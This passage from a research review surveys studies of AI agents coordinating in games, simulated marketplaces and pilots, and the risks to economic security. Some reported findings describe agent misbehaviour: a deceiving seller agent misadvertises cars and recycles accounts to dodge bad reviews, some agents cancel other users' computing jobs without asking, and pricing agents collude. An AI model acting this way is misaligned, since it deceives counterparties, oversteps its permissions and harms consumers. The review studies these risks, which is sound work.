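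The players were four open-weight models from 2024: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the cooperation rates from this October 2025 study.

| Group | Without messages | With one-word messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different model families | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from one family | 52.2% | 100% |

The agents quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well. The message is believable because a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the others do, so no player gains by announcing "stag" and then hunting hares.

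Messages were less helpful in a second game, where players could gain by lying. Each player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four players, so a player gets back only 0.4 of each token they put in. Players can also pay to punish one another. One-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 because other players exploited and punished agents that signalled cooperation.

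A one-word message is enough to establish a convention, but not to enforce a norm. When Madmoun and Lahlou multiplied the pot by 4 instead, messages led to full contributions and slightly higher payoffs, but a player then gets back a whole token for each one contributed and so loses nothing by contributing.

The same study found that lessons from earlier games can make agents worse partners. Before the main game with punishment, some agents played shorter games that reward cheating. Claude Opus 4.1 then wrote strategic lessons from those games for the agents' prompts. These agents earned 27% less than agents with no earlier experience. When the researchers replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully, agents earned 63% more. In 62% of the reasoning the researchers examined, agents with the lessons expected betrayal because of the earlier games. An agent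 that brings notes from a market where cheating is common into a more honest one could also wrongly expect betrayal.

### Conversations between agents

Longer conversations let agents explain themselves, but they also create more chances for misunderstanding. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested this with 32 models and small mazes. Each model first solved mazes alone. Two copies of the model then received the same maze, with about half the squares hidden from each, and had to agree on every move. Each pair's score was the share of the shortest route it completed, so a pair that stopped two steps short of the goal on an eight-step route scored 0.75.

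Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone, even when the single agent could see both incomplete maps. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The mismatch wasn't apparent at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. Similarly, 5/5 is the same date in British and American order, but confusing the two orders for 4/5 could put a delivery a month out.

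The opening message made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 spoke first, it defined the coordinate system, confirmed the starting point and asked for the missing information, but when it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's looser style.

The researchers then let o3 send only the first message before a weaker model took its place. This improved results substantially, although o3 had seen only half of the maze. When o3 instead joined a conversation between two weaker models partway through, it helped less the longer they had been talking. A firm that uses an inexpensive model for routine negotiations could have a stronger one write the opening message and specify the currency, units and delivery terms.

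Mixed pairs disagreed more often than pairs of copies, and some, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with GPT-4.1-mini, did worse than either model did with its own copy. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result in Hanabi, where different language models playing together scored between what the weaker and the stronger model scored with copies of themselves. By contrast, the self-play agents that Hu and colleagues tested in 2020 lost most of their points when they changed partners.

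The language models' scores had less room to fall, because the best models averaged only about 15 to 18 points out of 25. Their scores are also not directly comparable with the older ones, because Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing their last life. Hayler and colleagues point out that earlier studies of play with strangers scored such games as zero. Even with that difference, the results suggest that language models are less likely to fail completely with a new partner in Hanabi.

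### Copies of the same model

When firms license the same model, their agents will often meet copies of themselves in a market. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues had 13 models play single-round games with copies of themselves, without exchanging messages. They told each model that its counterparts were the same model. A score of 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike, so beating 0 is a fairly low bar.

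Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games, and Gemini reached 1 in five of the seven types. Many smaller open-weight models did well when both players had to choose the same action but badly when they had to choose different ones, with Gemma 3 12B and several others scoring below −0.5 in those games. Two copies of a model that reason in the same way tend to make the same choice. In a market, this could send every buyer's agent to the same supplier during a shortage.

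The open-weight models did much worse in team games with four to six agents, especially when each agent had three actions. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two stronger models on the team games because of the cost, so the decline may not apply to them.

Agents can also fail because they reason about each other to different depths. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor. They pass easily if one keeps going straight and the other expects this and steps aside. But if each expects the other to go straight, both step aside and may block each other again. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) identifies mismatched depths of reasoning as an important cause of failure between language-model agents. The paper introduces an agent that estimates its partner's depth during play and adjusts its own. This agent coordinated well with several types of partner.

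### Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

Most of the tests so far involve one game at a time and agents with a common goal. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a broader test for reinforcement-learning agents, with 21 games, including several in which interests conflict, and more than 80 test scenarios. Agents can practise each game without limit, but the test adds partners they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the ability being tested social generalisation.

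Leibo and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that does not know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore tests agents both as "visitors" in a group made up mostly of strangers and as "residents" in a group with only a few. Visitors often have to learn the existing group's conventions, while residents have to keep cooperating with each other when newcomers arrive.

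The results showed clear signs of overfitting. Some agents had trained to maximise the whole group's reward instead of their own. In two of the games, these agents did about as well as the self-interested agents when playing with their training partners, but with strangers their scores were closer to those of agents that moved at random. They had practised only with cooperative partners, so less cooperative strangers could exploit them.

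The Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, applied the same approach to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 25 competing teams wrote code that handled tasks such as memory, calculations and prompts for a model they did not train or choose. In the scenarios, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance, friends chose a pub, and contestants played small games on a reality show.

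Teams could practise on public scenarios and see their scores. The final test used 14 new scenarios, which introduced unfamiliar partners and changed details such as the place, time and number of players. Some of the new partners were not inclined to cooperate. The best entries also played one another.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Results varied widely, and the average in one scenario was close to 0.9. Only five entries did significantly better than the organisers' baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

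Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suggest that teams may have overfitted their code to the public scenarios. This is plausible, but the new scenarios might also have been harder, and the participants' reports are not enough to separate the two explanations.

The contest is also a poor guide to what current models can do. Every entry used Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024 that sometimes produced irrelevant output. Using one model made the competition fair, but it also meant that agents shared the same training text as the rival entries they met. Agents from firms that use different models would have less in common.

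## Agents in simulated and pilot marketplaces

In a marketplace, an agent has to find a seller, ask about the goods, agree on a price and pay. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to a bad purchase, even from a seller the agent knows, so a poor deal with a stranger is weak evidence that earlier coordination failed to carry over.

### Telling failed transfer from weak bargaining

Suppose the supermarket chain's purchasing agent gains 10 cents a litre with the seller it trained with, but only 4 cents with the wholesaler's agent. Its habits may not suit the new seller, or the new seller may bargain hard with everyone. The chain can find out which by looking at how other buyers do with the wholesaler's agent, including one that trained with it.

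| What the chain finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A buyer that trained with the wholesaler's agent gains 10 cents with it | The chain's agent failed to transfer |
| A buyer that trained with the wholesaler's agent also gains only 4 cents with it | The wholesaler's agent is a tougher opponent |
| The chain's agent gains only 4 cents with its own training partner too | The chain's agent bargains weakly |
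| Even agents that trained in the new marketplace gain only 4 cents there | The marketplace has a bad design |

Language models usually have no training partner in the market where researchers test them. Researchers can instead compare a model's results with unfamiliar partners to its results with a copy of itself, or to its results in a practice market that the developers used, as in the Concordia contest, which included haggling between fruit merchants. Most marketplace studies include neither comparison.

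Weak bargaining is a serious alternative explanation for failures with unfamiliar partners, because an agent that bargains badly with everyone may also do badly with strangers. According to *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), language models tended to reach deals that were too good for one side, whatever the scenario, and GPT-4.1-mini rarely changed its approach from one scenario to the next.

### A simulated market with agents on both sides

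In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which language models represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. For example, if a customer wanted crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, the customer's agent would search for restaurants, message some to ask about prices and amenities, and pay for one of the offers it received.

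The customer's gain from a purchase is:

gain = 2 × average price of the items × fit − price paid

Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If flautas cost $11 on average and the agent pays $10, the customer gains $12. If the restaurant turns out to have no live music, the customer loses the $10.

The researchers compared an ordinary search, which returned pages of ten businesses based on their menus, with an ideal search, which returned the three best matches. With the ordinary search, the commercial models did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items. With the ideal search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The models were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the market's design.

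When the ordinary search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many the search returned.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because agents tend to accept the first offer they receive. With every model tested, agents chose the first proposal 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. A business in such a market could gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its price.

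The agents in this study had no familiar sellers, so their habit of accepting the first offer is not evidence of failed transfer. They may well do the same with familiar sellers. Unusual tactics have also misled some negotiating agents, although the stronger models in this study mostly resisted them.

### Real goods and unequal agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees had Claude agents trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without checking with the employees.

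Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and employees later exchanged the goods their agents had traded there. Agents in that market closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

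In the mixed markets, employees made about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average for the same item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the average price differences may overstate the effect if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

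The price differences mostly moved money between employees, because the buyer kept whatever the seller missed out on. The missing deals are more like coordination failures, since both sides can lose when a sale doesn't happen. But the pilot had no all-Haiku market, so it is unclear whether Haiku agents would have closed more deals among themselves. The simplest explanation is that Haiku is a weaker bargainer. The pilot is also poor evidence about agents from different companies, because every agent was a Claude model.

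Employees did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the trades Haiku made for them. A firm may likewise need to measure its agent's results to find out that it does badly with unfamiliar suppliers.

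### People and software in the same bargaining game

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and earned the increase in the value of their chips.

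The researchers then replayed the games from the same starting positions with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a Bayesian agent they had written for this game. The Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values other players might place on each colour, with a probability for each, and drops values that don't fit the trades those players accept or refuse. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, assuming others will accept any trade that leaves them better off.

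With three colours, people achieved 59% of the maximum possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across all versions of the game, Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42–45% and the Bayesian agents achieved 74–80%.

People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, and other copies usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and their partners often refused.

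These habits could clash. Suppose one player values a blue chip at 20 cents, another values it at 90, and both value a green chip at 50. If they swap one blue chip for one green chip, the player giving up the blue chip gains 30 cents and the other gains 40. A Bayesian agent that wants blue chips might instead ask for two of them in return for one green chip, which would gain it $1.30 and its partner 10 cents. Another Bayesian agent would accept, but a person who expects an equal swap might refuse, much as players in ultimatum games turn down small offers.

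Qian and colleagues never mixed the three types, so nobody knows whether this would happen. Their scores are therefore closer to self-play scores than to cross-play scores. The Bayesian agents' lead might shrink among people, or grow among language models that give chips away. Testing mixed groups from the same starting positions would settle the question.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Agents might do badly with strangers because they misjudge what the strangers want. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the sale of a car to test how much it helps to know what the other side wants. The two sides had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

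The table shows each side's average result, where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the side's ideal deal. Each row covers 100 trials.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse. The seller's drop is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller.

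In their written reasoning, the agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly well before the talks ended. But sellers then moved towards what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return. For example, sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

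Cosentino and colleagues also required agents, before each offer, to name something they would give and something they wanted in return. The deals became no more efficient, and the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20% among informed agents.

The main experiment used Qwen3-235B for both sides. A copy of itself is about the most familiar partner a language model can have, so unfamiliarity probably did not cause these weak results. If the same seller conceded too much to an unfamiliar partner, that alone would not show that its coordination had failed to transfer.

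In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second language model with a programmed counterparty. Their test, TERMS-Bench, covers negotiations over a single price. The researchers know the counterparty's limit price, urgency and bargaining style, but the agent has to work them out. Thirteen language models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences in opponents cannot explain differences in their results.

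In a third of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides, and nearly every model never agreed to a deal in these cases. The table covers the negotiations where a deal was possible, except for the last column, which gives the error in each model's beliefs about the counterparty.

| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of the available gain | Error in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 0.222 |
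| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.601 | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 0.251 |
| Program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit in each offer | 99.9% | 0.387 | – |

Doubao closed the most deals of any language model but gained much less from its deals than Claude did. Grok had the most accurate beliefs of all 13 models but captured only a middling share of the gain. GPT-4o-mini did worse than a program that ignores the other side.

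To separate knowledge from bargaining skill, the researchers gave some models extra information. They first told a model the exact odds of each type of counterparty, given everything that had happened so far. They then told it the counterparty's actual type. With G for the average gain, the shortfall from the best strategy splits into three parts:

G(best) − G(ordinary) = [G(odds) − G(ordinary)] + [G(type) − G(odds)] + [G(best) − G(type)]

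The shortfall has three parts: losses from drawing poor conclusions from the evidence, losses from facts that nobody could have inferred, and losses from using full information badly. For Claude Opus 4.6, these made up 18%, 53% and 29% of the shortfall. For GPT-4o-mini, the third part made up 98%, so almost nothing it learned about the counterparty helped. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact odds closed only 1% of the gap, but telling it the actual type closed all of it.

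Some agents therefore gain little from a better guess about a stranger. All 13 models earned less when the counterparty's messages gave reliable clues about its style than when the messages gave none, though the difference was small for some.

Zhang and colleagues then retested 11 of the models with prices from 831 Amazon products. The range of prices acceptable to both sides became about ten times narrower relative to the range the agents could offer. The models' ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.90), although stronger models tended to gain from the switch and weaker ones to lose.

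This retest comes closer than most to the comparison in the milk example, because it puts the same agent in two settings. But none of the models had trained in either setting, and the counterparty followed the same rules in both. The result suggests that bargaining skill is fairly stable when goods and prices change, but it does not show what happens to habits an agent learned with one particular partner.

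### Training for one market

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) studied two ways a market of language models can fail, then trained a model to prevent them. In the first market, five firms sell an identical product that costs $1 a unit. They set prices and order stock each day for a simulated year. Consumers compare a few firms and buy from the cheapest.

When consumers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those run by GPT-5.4. These firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then charged more than three times the cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed. Each figure comes from only three simulated years.

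Telling firms to keep their prices above cost helped in some markets. But where consumers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt even when every firm had this instruction. The firms in each of these markets used the same model, so the crashes can happen without unfamiliar partners.

In the second market, 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers, and one deceiver controls several of the sellers. Its cars are all in poor condition, but it advertises them as better. When one of its seller accounts gets too many bad reviews, it closes that account and opens a new one with a good rating. The deceiver took less than 5% of revenue with three fake sellers and 10–17% with nine. Buyers also made fewer bids as the number of fake sellers rose.

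The researchers then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, in both markets against frozen copies of the original model. As the trained model improved, they made the task harder by telling fewer of the other firms to hold their prices or by adding fake sellers.

In the price market, a stability score rose from 0.39 to more than 0.6. The survival rate of rivals without instructions to hold their prices also rose, from zero to 68%. The average price settled near $2, which is twice the production cost but well below what the last surviving firm charged after a crash. In the car market, the model detected 92% of the fake sellers, up from 88%, while facing more of them.

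The model raised its combined score for stability, fraud detection, market survival and profit from 0.47 to 0.79 and came first among 20 models. It was also the only one that had practised in these markets. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it in markets unlike its training, such as ones where other agents keep adapting, so a firm that deployed it among unfamiliar rivals would not know how much of the improvement to expect.

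Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing transfer directly in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. They trained two small Qwen3 models to haggle over a single item, first on example negotiations between language models and then through practice with one fixed opponent. They then tested the models with opponents that had not been used in training.

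The examples roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but made them close fewer deals. Practice with the fixed opponent restored the number of deals, but the models lost some of the increase in their share. The researchers trace this to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible decision to walk away from a bad decision to accept.

After learning from the examples, the models also got a similar share of the gain on cheap and expensive items, even with unfamiliar opponents. Bergemann and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to bargain in proportion to an item's value instead of memorising prices. The finding is encouraging, but a model could get the same share at every price and still earn less from unfamiliar opponents than from the one it trained with.

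The same study includes a tournament among five larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and every pair negotiated over the same 600 products. Researchers can therefore tell a tough opponent from a poor match by checking how each model does with a copy of itself and how the other models do with its opponent. The best seller opened far above its cost, conceded gradually, and had both the highest share of the gain and the highest deal rate. Buyers that conceded quickly did worst on both measures.

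### One agent for each user or one for everyone

In most of these markets, each person or firm has its own agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what users lose under this arrangement when they share something scarce. They compared a single agent that served every user, which they call a coordinator, with a team of agents that each served one user. The 77 scenarios involved a computing budget, a queue of software changes before a release, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings.

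The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Agents in the teams could message one another. The first two rows give the share of the best possible outcome achieved. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs, in scenarios where the medical facts arrived over several calls.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
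|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The agents failed differently in each setting. In the computing scenarios, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

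Teams without messages did very badly with the computing budget, where Opus 5 reached only 7% of the best outcome. But messages did not always help. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% of the time with them.

The coordinator's results show that the models could do better, so weak individual skill cannot fully explain the gap. The difference came from dividing the work among agents that had separate users and incomplete information. Each team used copies of one model, so unfamiliar partners are an unlikely cause, and the study does not measure any further loss in performance when agents come from different developers.

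Some simple rule changes closed much of the gap. In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid before receiving the message. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the same orders without the check.

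## What the evidence implies for economic security

A failed deal between two agents costs their owners some profit. Such failures threaten economic security only if the losses are so large, frequent or sudden that people or firms cannot absorb them. Official definitions stress this ability to keep functioning. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards households as economically secure if they can meet their essential needs sustainably and with dignity. For firms, the nearest equivalent is operational resilience, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision defined in 2021 as a bank's ability to deliver critical operations through disruption. For countries, the European Union's 2023 economic security strategy lists risks to supply chains, critical infrastructure and sensitive technology, along with pressure from countries that exploit economic dependence.

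Trading agents could weaken economic security by leaving people who have weaker agents with worse deals, interrupting supplies, causing price swings, and colluding.

### Kinds of failure and who can fix them

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents fail to achieve a goal they share. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where the public needs them to compete.

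The failed milk sale counts as conflict under these definitions because the chain and the wholesaler want different prices. But the immediate cause was a misreading, which a clearer message format could fix.

To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two language models on different driving rules. One learned American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other learned Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without this training. Because the researchers chose opposite conventions, the experiment measures how much damage a mismatch can do, but not how often one would occur.

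Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, except where decisions take a split second or sending messages takes too many resources. But they think greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse. The results from the Cat and Dog game are less encouraging about miscoordination because stronger models were not consistently better partners, although the game did not let models talk freely.

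*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, covers who can prevent each failure. It distinguishes agents that all belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on rules, and agents that meet in open settings with no common authority. If the chain and the wholesaler trade through a marketplace, its operator can impose a message format and settle disputes. If their agents meet on the open web, each firm can control only its own agent, and Reid and colleagues advise it to treat every counterparty as untrusted.

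### Worse deals for people with weaker agents

Suppose a household lets an inexpensive agent choose its phone contract and buy its furniture. The agent meets sellers' agents that run on stronger models, and it pays too much or misses a good offer. The household sees a completed purchase and has nothing to compare it with, so it keeps using the agent and loses money again.

The price gap appeared on a small scale in Anthropic's office marketplace, where buyers with the weaker model paid $2.45 more for the same item. Deals in the real market averaged about $21.50, so the gap was roughly 11%. At that rate, a household that spent $500 a month through such an agent would lose about $57 a month. The true figure would probably be lower, because many shops don't haggle.

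This gap comes from bargaining skill and would exist even if every agent had trained with every other. Overfitting to a partner could widen it. Reid and colleagues describe agents that find a flaw in a counterparty and build a strategy around it. If a household agent learned from a generous simulated seller to accept the second offer, every copy would have the same flaw, and a seller would need to discover it only once.

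The gap could also widen over time. Reid and colleagues discuss a feedback loop in which the owners of capable agents win better deals, spend the gains on computing power and get even more capable agents. Experiments have shown only the first step, that stronger agents negotiate better, and the support for the rest of the loop is theoretical.

### Interrupted supply

A failed negotiation leads to a shortage in several steps. The order does not go through, stocks run down, and the buyer looks for another supplier. If many buyers use similar agents, they may all turn to the same supplier, which then runs out or raises its price.

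Whether customers notice depends mostly on how much stock the stores hold and how soon someone sees the problem. Suppose the supermarket chain holds three days of milk and needs two days to arrange a delivery by phone. If a manager learns of the failed talks on the first day, the new milk arrives in time. If the manager finds out only when the shelves are empty, the stores have no milk for two days.

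A misunderstanding can take longer to discover than a failed negotiation, because both agents report success. Reid and colleagues give the example of a "deadline" field, which two firms may interpret differently even when they use the same message format. If the chain takes it as the day the milk arrives and the wholesaler as the day it leaves the dairy, they discover the mistake only when the milk doesn't arrive on the day the chain expected.

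Firms already use agents on one side of such deals. According to Reid and colleagues, Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, and freight companies use agents to agree on rates with carriers. The suppliers and most of the carriers still negotiate through people. A person who receives a strange offer can ask what it means, so these deployments reveal little about what happens when both sides use agents. The evidence for that case comes from theory and from the bargaining and marketplace simulations.

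There is even less evidence for essential services such as electricity. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe how trading agents in a power grid might herd or collude, and warn that a mistake in an AI-run grid could cause a widespread blackout. They constructed these scenarios from existing research, and no one has yet tested them on a power grid.

### Price swings and the 2010 flash crash

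Automated traders can also do damage without trying to agree on anything. When several of them react to the same news, their trades move the price, and the new price prompts more trades.

This has happened in a real market. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*:

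1. At 2:32 p.m., on an already nervous day, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought some of these contracts and soon began selling them.
3. Their selling added to the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
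4. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency programs passed contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
5. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then recovered.

Meanwhile, the sharp fall had caused many firms' systems to pause automatically. This left so few buyers for some shares that they sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from those moments earlier. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss in share values at roughly $1 trillion. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash, so the interacting programs may not have been the only cause.

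The programs shared the same conventions for orders, and none of them needed another to choose a matching action. The market already had a common standard for messages, so introducing one would not have prevented the crash. However, the fund's program wrongly treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. High volume often does indicate this, but it did not while the same contracts were being resold repeatedly. In that respect, the program resembled an agent in a situation its training had not covered.

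### Fast withdrawals and official warnings

Newer agents might cause runs on funds and banks. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors who each decide whether to withdraw from a fund. Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. Language-model investors stayed in when the investments were sound, but they coordinated poorly and behaved unpredictably when conditions were middling.

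The paper attributes the Q-learning result to the "hot stove effect". A learner that gets a bad result from one option stops choosing it, and so never finds out that it usually pays. Every investor makes this same mistake, so they coordinate perfectly and the fund does worse as a result.

Similar timing is especially dangerous for a bank. Suppose a bank has enough cash to repay 15% of its deposits, and customers with 30% of the deposits use agents that withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. If all the agents react to the same news, they try to withdraw twice the bank's cash that morning. If they react to different signs and the withdrawals are spread evenly over ten days, the cash lasts five days, which gives the bank time to borrow.

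Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that agents could cause bank runs that unfold in minutes, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning that month. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee thinks this could happen even if each agent works as intended.

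Other officials have focused on trading. cash.ch's *KI-Agenten können laut Notenbankerin die Marktvolatilität in Stressphasen steigern* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that agents which react alike could amplify price swings in a crisis. Business Today's *AI could become the next financial shock* reports that the International Monetary Fund shares this concern and adds that many firms depend on the same few providers. In *A Policymaker’s View Of Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve governor Cook (2025) said that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability.

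These forecasts deserve some weight because they come from people with access to confidential information about banks. The evidence behind them is still being gathered. The Bank of England is studying whether agents herd, together with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. Business Quarter describes one of the Bank of England's projects, Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets.

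Officials worry mainly about agents that are too similar, but agents can also fail to coordinate because their conventions conflict. A measure that addresses one of these problems can make the other worse.

### High prices when coordination succeeds

When sellers' agents collude, households have less money for other things. If the product is fuel or electricity, poorer households lose a larger share of their income. Supplies continue, so the problem may go unnoticed.

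The best recorded evidence comes from German petrol stations. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose by about 36% after stations adopted pricing software in places with two or three competitors. At that rate, a station that had earned 10 cents a litre would earn 13.6 cents, and a household that bought 1,000 litres a year would pay €36 more. Assad and colleagues inferred from price movements which stations had adopted the software, and the software did not use language models. The evidence for language-model sellers comes only from simulations.

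The high prices that agents learn to charge with one rival mostly disappear when they face another, which gives customers some protection when firms train their agents separately. The protection is weaker if the agents keep adapting, or if competing firms buy the same software from one supplier.

### Recorded incidents and current use

The closest thing to a recorded incident with current agents comes from Barr, who said that large banks already see AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the bank cannot verify the agent or the customer's consent. He did not name the banks or say how often this happens. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have responded by restricting automated access. A household with a legitimate agent could then be unable to pay a bill because the bank's software cannot distinguish its agent from a thief's.

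This is a problem of identity and consent. The only evidence that current agents' conventions could clash in a live market comes from theory and experiments, and no one has documented a loss from such a clash.

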